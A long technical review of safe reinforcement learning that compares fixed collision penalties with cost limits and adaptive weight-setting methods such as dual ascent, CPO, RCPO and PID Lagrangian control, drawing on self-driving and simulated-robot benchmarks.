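Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward for a simulated roundabout shows how this can happen. At the best speed, the car earns 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10 points, about what the car earns in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 601.5 for crashing halfway through the trip and −50 for staying parked. Completing the trip earns 1,225, so crashing is still worse than finishing, but almost all of the difference is the reward missed on the second half of the trip.

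The other two reward functions ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated the break-even risk that the continuity axiom requires. They looked for the success rate p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection gives 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. The return is −1 for staying parked until time runs out, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash halfway. The equation gives p = 0.835, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked even if the car crashes on almost one attempt in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash once every 0.11 kilometres.

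Under the strictest of the nine, from Cai and colleagues, a crash every 1.02 kilometres would be acceptable. That is about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. By the same calculation, Isele and colleagues would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to roughly 180,000 to match even that driver's crash rate.

The comparison depends on assumptions about speeds and distances, and it ignores discounting. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. More importantly, the break-even point only compares driving with not driving at all, and it doesn't show how the designers' cars drove. A car trained on one of these rewards might crash much less often than the break-even point, because every crash still lowers its return.

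Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach a car that is just learning to drive never to move, but they separate the reward that defines the task from any temporary change that helps the agent learn. A designer could begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

In practice, researchers rarely make that separation. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. A weight chosen this way reflects what helped one algorithm learn, and probably not how bad anyone thinks a crash is. This supports Ramirez and colleagues' worry that tuning can hide a decision about safety. But the analysis shows that outsiders can audit a weight, because Knox and colleagues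 could tell, without training a car, which rewards favoured a crash over staying parked and how much risk the other two allowed.

### A limit is also a chosen number

Ray and colleagues call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", and there is no mathematical reason why 0.05 collisions per trip is more correct than 0.04. The advantage of a limit is that it is stated in units such as collisions, which an inspector can count without knowing how the designer scaled the reward.

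A stricter limit takes more trips to check. To be about 95% confident that a robot's collision rate is below 5%, an inspector would need to see roughly 60 trips without a collision. For a limit of one in 100,000, the inspector would need to see about 300,000 such trips.

A measurable quantity can also be a poor measure of safety. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't reflect how difficult the driving was or how serious an accident the driver averted. A cautious safety driver can prevent collisions by taking over more often, but this makes the figure worse.

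Limits have another weakness that weights do not. The agent is not penalized for risk below the limit, so it will use up its whole allowance for a trivial gain. With a limit of 0.15 collisions per trip, the two-route robot would take the shortcut even if it earned only a hundredth of a point more than the safe route. Yet no gain is large enough to justify exceeding the limit, even if the shortcut would get urgent medicine to a patient.

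Because the limit applies to an average, safe trips can also offset dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and half of the robot's trips have no shortcut and no risk. The robot may then take the shortcut on every trip that has one. If all its trips have a shortcut, it may take it on only half of them. A pedestrian on the shortcut faces more danger because the robot also makes safe deliveries elsewhere. Szepesvári's essay gives a small example of the same effect, in which the best policy depends on how often the agent starts in each state. Under a fixed penalty, the best choice on one trip doesn't depend on what happens on the others.

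Szepesvári also points out that a limit may require randomised policies, which raise accountability problems. A company would find it hard to explain that its car hit someone after a random draw had selected the riskier route. Recording the random numbers would make the decision reproducible but no easier to justify. The randomisation can at least be limited, because a finite task with n constraints has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. Banning randomisation lowers the two-route robot's return by one point, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard.

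### When safety is a preference

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often the better choice when the designer wants to discourage something but has no clear threshold for it. A hard limit would then draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior than the problem justifies. For example, Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like, which frightens the passenger even when it is safe. A designer might reasonably accept a little of this discomfort for a faster trip, but would struggle to say how much is too much.

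Many safety problems include both a requirement and a preference. A city might refuse to license a delivery robot that collides with something on more than 5% of trips, but still want fewer collisions than that. The designer can express both by maximising J_r − λJ_c subject to J_c ≤ d. The limit rules out unacceptable policies, and the weight keeps the robot from accepting more collisions within the limit for trivial gains in reward. The designer has to set two numbers instead of one, but each has a clear meaning: d is the highest collision rate the city will tolerate, and λ is how much reward avoiding a collision is worth below that rate.

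## How do adaptive methods set the weight during training?

An adaptive method measures the current policy's cost, compares it with a limit set by the designer, and adjusts the penalty weight before training continues. The simplest rule reacts late, so the cost tends to swing above and below the limit. Most later methods are meant to reduce these swings. The designer still has to tune each method's settings, which determine how strongly the weight reacts.

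### Dual ascent

The basic rule is called dual ascent. After each round k of training, it sets

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(J_c(πₖ) − d))

where η is the step size. The weight rises in proportion to the excess over the limit and falls when cost is below the limit. It never drops below zero, since a negative weight would reward the agent for causing harm.

Suppose the two-route robot has a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip and finds its best route in every round. The weight starts at zero, and the step size is 120. The shortcut exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the weight rises by 6 in each round that the robot takes it.

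| Round | Weight | Best route | Collisions per trip | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +6 |
| 2 | 6 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +6 |
| 3 | 12 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +6 |
| 4 | 18 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +6 |
| 5 | 24 | Safe route | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 18 | Shortcut | 0.1 | +6 |
| 7 | 24 | Safe route | 0 | −6 |

From the fourth round on, the weight alternates between 18 and 24. The two resulting policies average exactly 0.05 collisions and a return of 9, but neither is what the designer wants on its own, so the designer would have to deploy a mixture of the two, as described earlier.

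The average comes out right because the weight keeps a running total of past violations. Adding up the updates over K rounds gives

average excess over the limit ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK)

As long as the weight stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. After 100 rounds, the robot has spent 52 on the shortcut, for an average of 0.052 collisions per trip.

Because the weight starts at zero, it can reach 20 only after the excesses add up to 20/η. With a step size of 12, the robot would take the shortcut for 34 rounds before its first switch, compared with four rounds at a step size of 120. The weight would then alternate between 19.8 and 20.4, much closer to the ideal value of 20 than with the larger step size, but the robot would still switch routes every round.

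### Why cost overshoots and oscillates

Real agents change their behaviour gradually, which makes the swings longer. Let θ again be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut, and suppose θ changes at a rate of 2 − 0.1λ, the slope of the penalised return. If the weight follows dual ascent in continuous time, the two equations combine into

θ″ + 0.01η(θ − 0.5) = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a frictionless spring, so the robot swings back and forth around the ideal mixture of 0.5 and never settles. λ keeps rising while the robot takes the shortcut too often, and it peaks only when the collision rate falls back to the limit. By then λ is well above 20, so the robot continues past the ideal mixture towards the safe route.

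In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. Cost and weight oscillated throughout training, with the weight a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Control engineers call a rule that responds only to accumulated error integral control, and this lag is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Even if the weight happened to start at λ*, it would still oscillate, because each round only partly optimises the policy.

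Lag also causes trouble when the agent learns a new skill, as in the Ant-Circle cost spike near iteration 350. Achiam and colleagues' adaptive baseline there used dual ascent with a step size of 0.01 and a starting weight of zero, and little would have raised the weight before the ant could run. If the running ant had a cost of 30 against the limit of 10, the weight would rise by 0.2 per update. It would take five updates to reach 1, which was too small even as a fixed weight. Each update used 100,000 steps of experience, so the ant would spend half a million steps over the limit.

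### RCPO: three learning speeds

RCPO, the adaptive method in the torque experiment, runs dual ascent alongside an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts future reward. Tessler and colleagues update three things at different speeds:

- The critic, the fastest, moves its prediction V(s) towards r − λc + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state.
- The policy moves more slowly, in the direction that increases the critic's prediction.
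- The weight, the slowest, moves by η(J_c − d) and stays between zero and a maximum, λ_max.

The separation makes each learner's target nearly stationary. The critic can learn the value of the current policy before the policy changes much, and the policy can adapt to the current weight before the weight changes much.

For the convergence proof, the step sizes must also shrink over time. Their sums must be infinite, so that the weight can move as far as necessary. The sums of their squares must be finite, so that noise averages out. The ratio of the weight's step to the policy's must also tend to zero. Steps of 1/k for the weight and 1/k^0.6 for the policy would satisfy all three conditions. After 10,000 updates, the weight's step would be about one-fortieth of the policy's.

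RCPO measures cost in two ways. The critic learns from discounted cost, so it can update one step at a time. The designer may want to limit something else, such as average torque, so RCPO updates the weight from that quantity, measured over complete episodes. The discounted cost only guides the policy. In the Mars rover task, with failure limits of 1% and 50%, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version of dual ascent without this guide.

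Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the real limit. Otherwise, the agent could get stuck at a point where no small change reduces the penalty but the limit is still violated. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best feasible policy, and it doesn't cover the policies produced during training. Deliberately updating the weight slowly makes those policies worse because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, many of them may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

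### CPO: a new multiplier at every update

CPO avoids the slow accumulation by calculating the weight from scratch at each update. It looks for the best policy that keeps predicted cost within the limit, but only inside a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's. The predictions rely on data from the current policy, so they become unreliable outside this region.

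Let x be the change in the network's parameters. Achiam and colleagues approximate the problem as

maximise gᵀx subject to (J_c − d) + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of return and cost, H is a matrix that measures how much a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour, and δ is the size of the trust region. The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/s, with λ = max(0, [gᵀH⁻¹b + s(J_c − d)] / bᵀH⁻¹b)

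The number s scales the step to fit the trust region. The first term in the brackets is large when changes that increase return also increase cost, and the second grows with the amount by which cost currently exceeds the limit. If a step chosen only to increase return would not take cost over the limit, λ is zero.

When a robot already takes the shortcut half the time, its cost is exactly at the limit and the second term is zero. If θ is the only parameter, g is 2 and b is 0.1, so λ is 2/0.1 = 20. CPO would find this ideal weight in one calculation, without needing a history of violations, and the penalty would cancel the reward's effect on θ. The robot would keep taking the shortcut half the time, whereas dual ascent would move it past that point.

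When no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores reward and takes the largest allowed step that reduces cost. It checks the estimated cost of every proposed update and shortens the step if necessary.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's first action changes expected future cost. This bound is very loose. With the paper's δ of 0.01 and γ of 0.995, it is about 5,600 times ε, while the cost limits in the experiments were 10 or lower. But in the two tasks with a simple point-shaped robot, CPO kept cost almost exactly at the limit.

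The method needs more computation per update than dual ascent, mainly to handle H and to test shorter steps. Its weight also doesn't depend on earlier updates, so an error in one batch's gradients directly affects that update's weight.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues kept dual ascent's simplicity and added two terms from PID control, a standard technique in engineering. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. In each round, the method calculates the current error e = J_c − d and updates

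I ← max(0, I + e)

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,previous))

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. When K_P and K_D are zero, the weight update is ordinary dual ascent with a step size of K_I.

The proportional term reacts to the current error, so the weight jumps as soon as cost exceeds the limit and drops as soon as it falls below. In the spring equation for the two-route robot, it adds friction:

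θ″ + 0.01K_P·θ′ + 0.01K_I(θ − 0.5) = 0

The swings now die out, and the robot settles at θ = 0.5. Some problems provide some damping themselves, because the reward or cost is a nonlinear function of the policy. The two-route problem provides none because its reward and cost are both linear.

The derivative term raises the weight when cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. Suppose the robot's collision rate climbs from 0.02 to 0.04 in one round, against a limit of 0.05. If the integral is zero, K_P is 100 and K_D is 500, the proportional term contributes −1 and the derivative term contributes 10, so the weight is 9. When cost falls, the derivative term is zero, so it doesn't hinder the decrease.

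The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms are zero once the cost stays exactly at the limit. Only the accumulated total can then hold the weight at 20.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move around an arena with hazards. On one task with a four-legged robot, dual ascent with a small step size produced large, slow swings in cost. A large step size removed the swings but reduced return, apparently because the weight kept jumping between extremes. Adding proportional control mostly eliminated oscillations for K_I above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1, so the usable range spanned a factor of about a thousand. On another task, derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

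Control theory assumes that the control has a predictable effect. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024), which applies a related controller to constrained problems in general, assumes that a higher multiplier reduces violation. That holds for an optimal policy, but not always for a partly trained one, as the torque experiment on Humanoid showed. If a higher weight increased violation, the controller would keep raising the weight and violation would keep increasing.

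### What the designer still has to choose

The limit is the most important choice. If no policy can meet it, dual ascent never stops raising the weight. Suppose even the safe route had 0.02 collisions per trip and the limit were 0.01. With a step size of 120, the weight would grow by at least 1.2 every round, until the reward hardly mattered. A maximum weight stops this growth, but it is one more number to set, and if it is below λ*, the agent may never meet the limit.

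#### Step size and gains

A step size that is too small lets violations continue, and one that is too large makes the agent overcautious. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 for their dual-ascent baseline and kept 0.01 because it performed better. Stooke and colleagues set their PID gains by hand.

The right values depend on the scale of the reward, even though the limit does not. If the rewards were ten times as large, dual ascent with a step size of 120 would need 34 rounds on the shortcut, instead of four, to reach the robot's ideal weight. Tessler and colleagues call RCPO "reward agnostic", which is a fair description of the requirement it enforces, but how quickly it enforces that requirement depends on the reward's scale.

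Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so a weight of 1 always gives the two equal influence. When they scaled the rewards of one task by 0.1, 1 and 10, training was nearly identical each time. They also divide the objective by 1 + λ, so that a large weight λ doesn't change the policy too much.

#### Starting weight

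Starting the weight at zero makes sense if the untrained agent is harmless. A designer who worries about early violations might start with a high weight and let it come down. Achiam and colleagues found that in the two tasks with the point robot, a starting weight of 1,000 kept cost within the limit but substantially reduced return.

This is because cost cannot fall below zero, so the update rule can lower the weight by at most η·d per update. In one of the tasks, the limit d was 5 and the step size η was 0.01, so the weight would need at least 20,000 updates to fall from 1,000 to zero. In the other, with a limit of 0.1, it would need at least a million. A high starting weight also gives no lasting protection, because the agent can still learn new behavior that requires a higher weight after the weight has come down, as the ant did when it began to run.

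#### Cost estimator

Errors in the measured collision rate carry over into the weight. If the robot's true collision rate is exactly at the limit and each round has 100 trips, chance alone moves the weight by about 2.6 per round at a step size of 120. The derivative term is more sensitive to this noise because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. With K_D at 500, chance could easily add 15 to the weight. For this reason, Stooke and colleagues smooth the measurements for the proportional and derivative terms, although smoothing brings back some of the delay that these terms are meant to remove.

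CPO depends on the estimator differently because it needs the gradient of the cost as well as its level. Achiam and colleagues had to tune how strongly the estimator discounted later costs. Without this discounting, the estimator greatly overestimated the gradient for the more complex robots, and CPO took unsafe steps.

### Recent update rules

Several newer methods each address a particular fault in these algorithms.

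#### A poor starting weight after pretraining

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn first from recorded data and then by trial and error. If the first phase produces a penalty weight, that weight can be useless in the second. On a task where a ball moves in a circle, one method finished the first phase with a weight of about 1,500, while the second phase needed about 0.65. Starting dual ascent at 0.65 controlled cost well, but starting at zero led to significant violations and slower learning.

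The researchers use a PID controller that adjusts its own gains, so the designer doesn't need to guess the starting weight. In each round, the proportional gain changes to

K_P × (1 + α(average recent cost − d)/average recent cost)

and the integral gain follows the same pattern. With a limit of 20, an average cost of 40 and α = 0.1, both gains rise by 5%. They fall again when cost is below the limit, and the derivative gain rises when cost is volatile. Each gain stays between a tenth and ten times its initial value. The same settings worked on every task in the paper, whereas an ordinary PID controller often let cost rise well above the limit. The pretrained cost estimates also needed correcting before trial-and-error learning began. Without that correction, the new controller did little better than simple fine-tuning.

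#### Phase lag and sensitive gains

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID gains rarely transfer well between tasks and that the weight still reacts late. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates the combined effect of everything that pushes cost away from its intended value and compensates for it.

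They also replace the fixed limit with a target that tightens gradually. If training starts at a steady cost of 100 and the limit is 25, the target after time t is

25 + 75(1 + at)e^(−at)

where a sets the speed. The target is about 80 at t = 1/a, 40 at 3/a and 28 at 5/a. This avoids a sudden jump in the weight at the start, but it deliberately tolerates early violations, which makes it a poor fit for training on a physical robot.

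After substitution, the full rule is a PID controller that tracks this moving target, with a small correction for the target's acceleration and gains that depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations. They also derive a minimum value for one gain that guarantees stability, and present it as a replacement for trial-and-error tuning. However, the formula requires bounds on how strongly cost responds to changes during training, which a designer would seldom know in advance.

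#### Corrections that ignore how steep the constraint is

*CSPO* addresses two faults of dual ascent: the weight responds late, and it penalises a given excess equally whether cost is very sensitive to the policy or hardly sensitive at all. When a small change in the policy greatly reduces cost, a strong correction overshoots. When cost barely responds, a weak correction takes too long. The method keeps the ordinary weight and adds a temporary boost while the policy exceeds the limit:

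effective weight = λ + α · max(0, J_c − d)/‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient. If the gradient is half as long, the boost is four times as large, and the resulting push on the policy is twice as large. The boost disappears once the policy complies, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

The setting α, between 0 and 1, is roughly the fraction of the excess that one correction aims to remove. The experiments set α to 0.85 for walking and running tasks and to 0.3 for navigation. The paper also proposes setting α automatically to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. The main weakness is that the boost relies on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when unsafe events are rare.

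#### All-or-nothing responses

Dual ascent moves the weight in small steps partly because the exact answer for a fixed policy is extreme: the largest weight allowed if cost is even slightly above the limit, and zero if it is slightly below. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces this switch with a smooth response. Between zero and the maximum, the new weight satisfies

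λ = β(c + m(λ) − d)

where c is the average cost of recent episodes, m(λ) is another average that gives more influence to episodes with a high penalised return, and β sets the strength. A short numerical search finds the solution in each round, so there is no step size.

If every episode has the same cost, m equals c, and the penalty begins once the cost passes half the limit. With a limit of 25 and the paper's β of 0.1, the weight is zero at a cost of 12.5, rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20, and reaches 2.5 at the limit.

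This early response kept cost within the limit more often. On a simulated ant with a speed constraint, the share of training updates that exceeded the limit fell from 38.7% with dual ascent to 6.7%. However, the weight moved about eleven times as much per update, on average, as it did with dual ascent. Penalising early doesn't alone explain the whole improvement, since a version that always started penalising at half the limit still exceeded it in 24.8% of updates.

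Unlike dual ascent, the rule has no running total that can move the weight to whatever value the task requires. In the constant-cost example, it can hold cost exactly at the limit only if the ideal weight is 2.5. The paper's optimality result requires β to equal λ*/m(λ*), which depends on the unknown ideal weight. A poor choice of β can reduce return or leave some violation of the limit. The choice may matter little in practice, because every β tested on the ant, from 0.1 upwards, kept average cost below the limit and return within 4% of the best.

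#### A weight that stops adapting after training

All of these methods normally stop adjusting the weight once training ends. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs dual ascent during deployment, as state augmentation does. After each episode, the method subtracts the budget from the episode's cost, divides the result by the largest budget used in that environment, multiplies by the step size, and adds this to the weight. The policy's parameters stay fixed. The division removes the units of cost, so the same step size, expressed as a fraction of the maximum weight, works in every environment. The maximum weight still has to come from the training tasks. The weight restarts at zero in each deployment, so it cannot make the first episode safer, and each later adjustment depends on the cost of a single episode.

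## Do adaptive methods beat a well-chosen fixed penalty?

Adaptive methods usually do better than a well-chosen fixed penalty, but their advantage is clearer in tuning effort than in the final policy. In the largest comparison so far, one or the other of two adaptive methods had the best result in 13 of 16 settings and a fixed weight did in two, but many margins were small and neither adaptive method won consistently. Adaptive methods need less tuning because one setting can work for many tasks and limits, while a fixed weight has to change with each. Violations during training depend heavily on how quickly the weight reacts, and a large fixed penalty can limit them better than an adaptive one that starts at zero.

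### Sixteen comparisons on simulated robots

The best evidence on final policies comes from *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), which uses eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks, a simple robot moves around a flat arena while avoiding hazards. In the other four, the simulated robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant must run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit.

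On each task, the researchers trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each 21% larger than the one before, using ten seeds per weight. They plotted cost against weight, smoothed the curve and found the weight where it crossed the cost limit. They then trained ten agents with that weight, ten with dual ascent and ten with a PID controller, and repeated this for a second limit. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the results are averages over the last 5% of training. The table shows half of the 16 settings, listing cost and then return, with results within the limit in bold.

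| Task | Cost limit | Fixed weight | Dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | **3.9 / 43.4** | **9.6 / 42.4** | **4.1 / 41.3** |
| Circle | 25 | **4.8 / 45.2** | **19.9 / 41.8** | **23.4 / 46.1** |
| Goal | 10 | **8.5 / 5.8** | **9.1 / 6.6** | 27.5 / 22.3 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 / 23.8 | 25.5 / 22.8 | 30.8 / 24.7 |
| Walker2d | 25 | **3.0 / 2669** | **22.6 / 3128** | 29.8 / 3132 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | **283.8 / 4089** | **315.4 / 2940** | **387.0 / 3366** |
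| Ant | 25 | **0.5 / −2602** | 27.8 / 3387 | **18.6 / 3332** |
| Ant | 400 | 506.3 / 4023 | **323.5 / 2727** | **376.7 / 2204** |

In seven of the 16 settings, dual ascent had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. PID did in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining setting, Goal with a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. Dual ascent also met the limit most often, in 12 settings compared with nine for each of the others, and never exceeded it by more than 11%.

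Many of these wins could be due to chance. The fixed weight won Circle at a limit of 10 by one point of return, while the standard deviation between runs was 3 to 5 points. Its other win, on HalfCheetah, was by 723 points, with a standard deviation of almost 2,000.

Comparing averages also favours methods that land just under the limit, but a designer deploys the policy from a single run, which may exceed it. On Circle with a limit of 10, dual ascent had an average cost of 9.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4. If the costs of individual runs followed a bell curve, about 44% of them would exceed the limit. The fixed weight had an average cost of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 2.6, so under the same assumption about 1% of its runs would exceed the limit, and its return was no lower. Because of this variation, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than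 they need.

### How good were the fixed weights?

The sweep was thorough, but it often led to poor weights. At a limit of 25, agents with the fixed weight used about a quarter of the allowed cost or less on five of the eight tasks. On Circle, weights of 0.8 and 1.07 were supposed to give costs of 25 and 10, but they gave 4.8 and 3.9. Spoor and colleagues attribute deviations from the trade-off curve to smoothing, which can make a sudden drop in cost look gradual. For Hopper at a limit of 400, the chosen weight of 0.07 was outside the range they had swept.

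The comparison understates what the best constant weight could do. A designer who looked at the measured costs would have tried a slightly smaller weight on these tasks and would probably have gained some return. In the most extreme case, Ant at a limit of 25, the agents almost never broke the speed limit, but their average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so the ten runs must have differed enormously.

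The constant weights were also not fixed in the ordinary sense, because all the agents used Stooke and colleagues' gradient balancing, which rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. For the two-route robot, the reward gradient is 2 and the cost gradient is 0.1, so balancing multiplies the cost gradient by 20. The threshold between the routes is then λ = 1, and it stays at 1 if the designer multiplies every reward by ten. If the gradients change during training, the effective penalty in points of return per unit of cost changes with them, even though λ is constant.

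Balancing probably made the search for a fixed weight easier. All 16 chosen weights were between 0.07 and 7.95, although typical returns ranged from less than 1 to several thousand across tasks. A designer who subtracts λc from the reward without balancing might have to search a much wider range.

The PID controller's failure on Goal with a limit of 10 is weak evidence about PID control in general, because the study tested only one setting, which may have been too slow. Its integral gain was 0.0001, while the step size for dual ascent was 0.035. The PID agents finished with an excess of 17.5. At that excess, the integral term adds 0.00175 to the weight per update, compared with 0.61 for dual ascent. The weight started at 1, and the sweep put the right value at 4.67, so reaching it at that rate would take about 2,100 updates. A whole run had 1,750 epochs (rounds of training), so the controller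 may not have had enough time if the weight changed once per epoch.

### Benchmarks that leave out a tuned fixed weight

Most earlier comparisons tested adaptive methods against one another. The best known is the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark by Ray and colleagues, whose 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels. They set a cost limit of 25 per episode and trained three seeds per environment. Their adaptive methods were CPO and two versions of dual ascent, one built on PPO and one on TRPO.

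| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Average cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with dual ascent | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO with dual ascent | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

Each figure is a percentage of the result for PPO with no constraint. Dual ascent roughly enforced the limit, while CPO exceeded it in almost every environment. This reversed the ranking in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors matter more in these harder environments. They also tested CPO without the learned predictor of future failures that the 2017 experiments had added to the cost.

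The dual-ascent agents lost much of their return by complying with the safety constraints. On Doggo, a four-legged robot, they kept 0% and 5% of the unconstrained return, which resembles the collapse that follows an oversized fixed weight. The benchmark's only fixed-penalty agents had a weight of zero, so its results cannot show whether a nonzero fixed weight would have given a better compromise between return and safety.

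*GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, reached a similar ranking. Lagrangian methods were the most effective for safety, followed by methods related to CPO, but the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms. *CRAX* did include a fixed penalty, with an arbitrary weight of 1, alongside six constrained methods on eight tasks, and no method dominated. That is a respectable result for an untuned weight, but it doesn't show how well a tuned one could do.

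### Fixed and learned weights for a power plant

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) compares learned weights with several fixed ones on a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor. The agent adjusts the plant's output to follow demand and must keep two temperatures within limits that change over time. The learned method has a separate weight for each temperature. Both weights start at zero and can only rise, which prevents the oscillations of ordinary dual ascent.

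| Weight | Time in violation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.15% | −251.8 |
| 0.1 | 37.0% | −1,600.3 |
| 0.2 | 9.2% | −746.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.39% | −261.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.33% | −258.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.49% | −273.0 |

The score is the reward for following demand minus the number of violations. The best fixed weight came within 3% of the learned method's score, but its agent spent about twice as long in violation (0.33% of the time, compared with 0.15%). Violations also rose when the fixed weight increased from 0.4 to 0.5, probably because of imperfect training, since perfect training would rule out such a rise. The difference between the fixed weight and the learned method is about the same size as that rise and could have the same cause.

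The choice of network made a bigger difference. When Sun and colleagues gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, the learned weights led to violations 8% of the time and a score of −450.3. With the simpler network, all three of the larger fixed weights did better.

The learned weights ended up close to 0.4 and 0.5, so the adaptive method's main benefit was finding this region without a sweep. That saved only a few runs here, because the sweep covered five values and three of them worked well.

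### How many training runs does each approach need?

The sweep used 2,000 of the 2,480 runs by Spoor and colleagues, or roughly 46,000 of 57,000 processor-core hours. That is 250 runs per task, compared with ten for dual ascent at each limit, and the results table does not count any of them against the fixed weight. An ordinary designer would use fewer runs, for example with one seed per weight and the seven-run bisection described earlier, but the measurements would be much noisier.

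The extra training runs in a sweep do have one advantage. They trace the whole trade-off curve, so the designer can choose a limit afterwards and read off a suitable weight. An adaptive method typically has to be retrained for each limit. A designer who knows the limit in advance doesn't need most of the curve.

Dual ascent used the same step size of 0.035 in all 16 settings, while the fixed weight had to change in each one. On the Push task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the chosen weight from 0.73 to 2.24. This contrast is the strongest evidence in the study for adaptive methods, although gradient balancing must have helped the one step size work in every setting.

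Ramirez and colleagues tested how sensitive their simple classifier was to the penalty weight and to the step size for dual ascent. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried hit the 70% target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 hit it, from 0.00215 to 100, a range of more than 40,000 to one. The five smallest step sizes missed because the penalty weight grew too slowly to reach its final value within 10,000 iterations.

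The difference arises because a penalty weight determines which solution is best, while a step size mostly determines how fast the weight reaches its final value. Nearly all the successful step sizes led to the same final weight. However, the classifier is a much easier case than a robot because its training uses all the data at every step, which leaves no sampling noise for a large step size to amplify. In reinforcement learning, a large step size can make the weight jump between extremes, as it did for Stooke and colleagues.

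Some problems also require choosing more than a step size. On the cosine problem, which no fixed weight can solve, Ramirez and colleagues found that plain dual ascent either oscillated or stopped at one end of the range. Adding a proportional term with enough damping gave the right answer at every limit they tested, but the amount of damping must also be chosen.

Extra settings don't always improve an adaptive method enough to justify tuning them. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID controller and ordinary dual ascent, even after considerable tuning, and none of the Lagrangian methods converged on the Reacher task. If a designer has to search over step sizes or gains for each new task, an adaptive method loses much of its advantage over searching for a fixed weight.

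#### Tuning for legged robots

Tuning is especially laborious for walking robots, whose rewards have many terms. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct values to select, and estimate that adjusting one value may take four more training runs. At that rate, adjusting all 11 in turn would take 44 runs, and more if changing one value means readjusting another.

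Constraints can replace some reward terms. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) applied constrained training to six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, in simulation and the real world. The controllers crossed difficult terrain that had previously required considerable reward engineering. This is good evidence that constraints work on physical robots, but it doesn't show how many runs a careful search for fixed weights would have needed.

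### Which approach causes fewer violations during training?

A method can produce a safe final policy after thousands of accidents, so Ray and colleagues also report the average cost per step over all of training. In their benchmark, episodes have 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25, so an average of 0.025 means that the mean cost per training episode equaled the limit. Dual ascent reduced this average by about three-quarters compared with unconstrained PPO. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can hide large swings, because a run that alternates between safe and very unsafe episodes can have the same average as a steady one.

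Averages can also hide rare, severe episodes. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, *Saute RL* reports an average cost during training of 16.7 for dual ascent and 13.7 for PID. But in the worst 1% of cases, the cost was at least 64 with dual ascent and at least 83 with PID.

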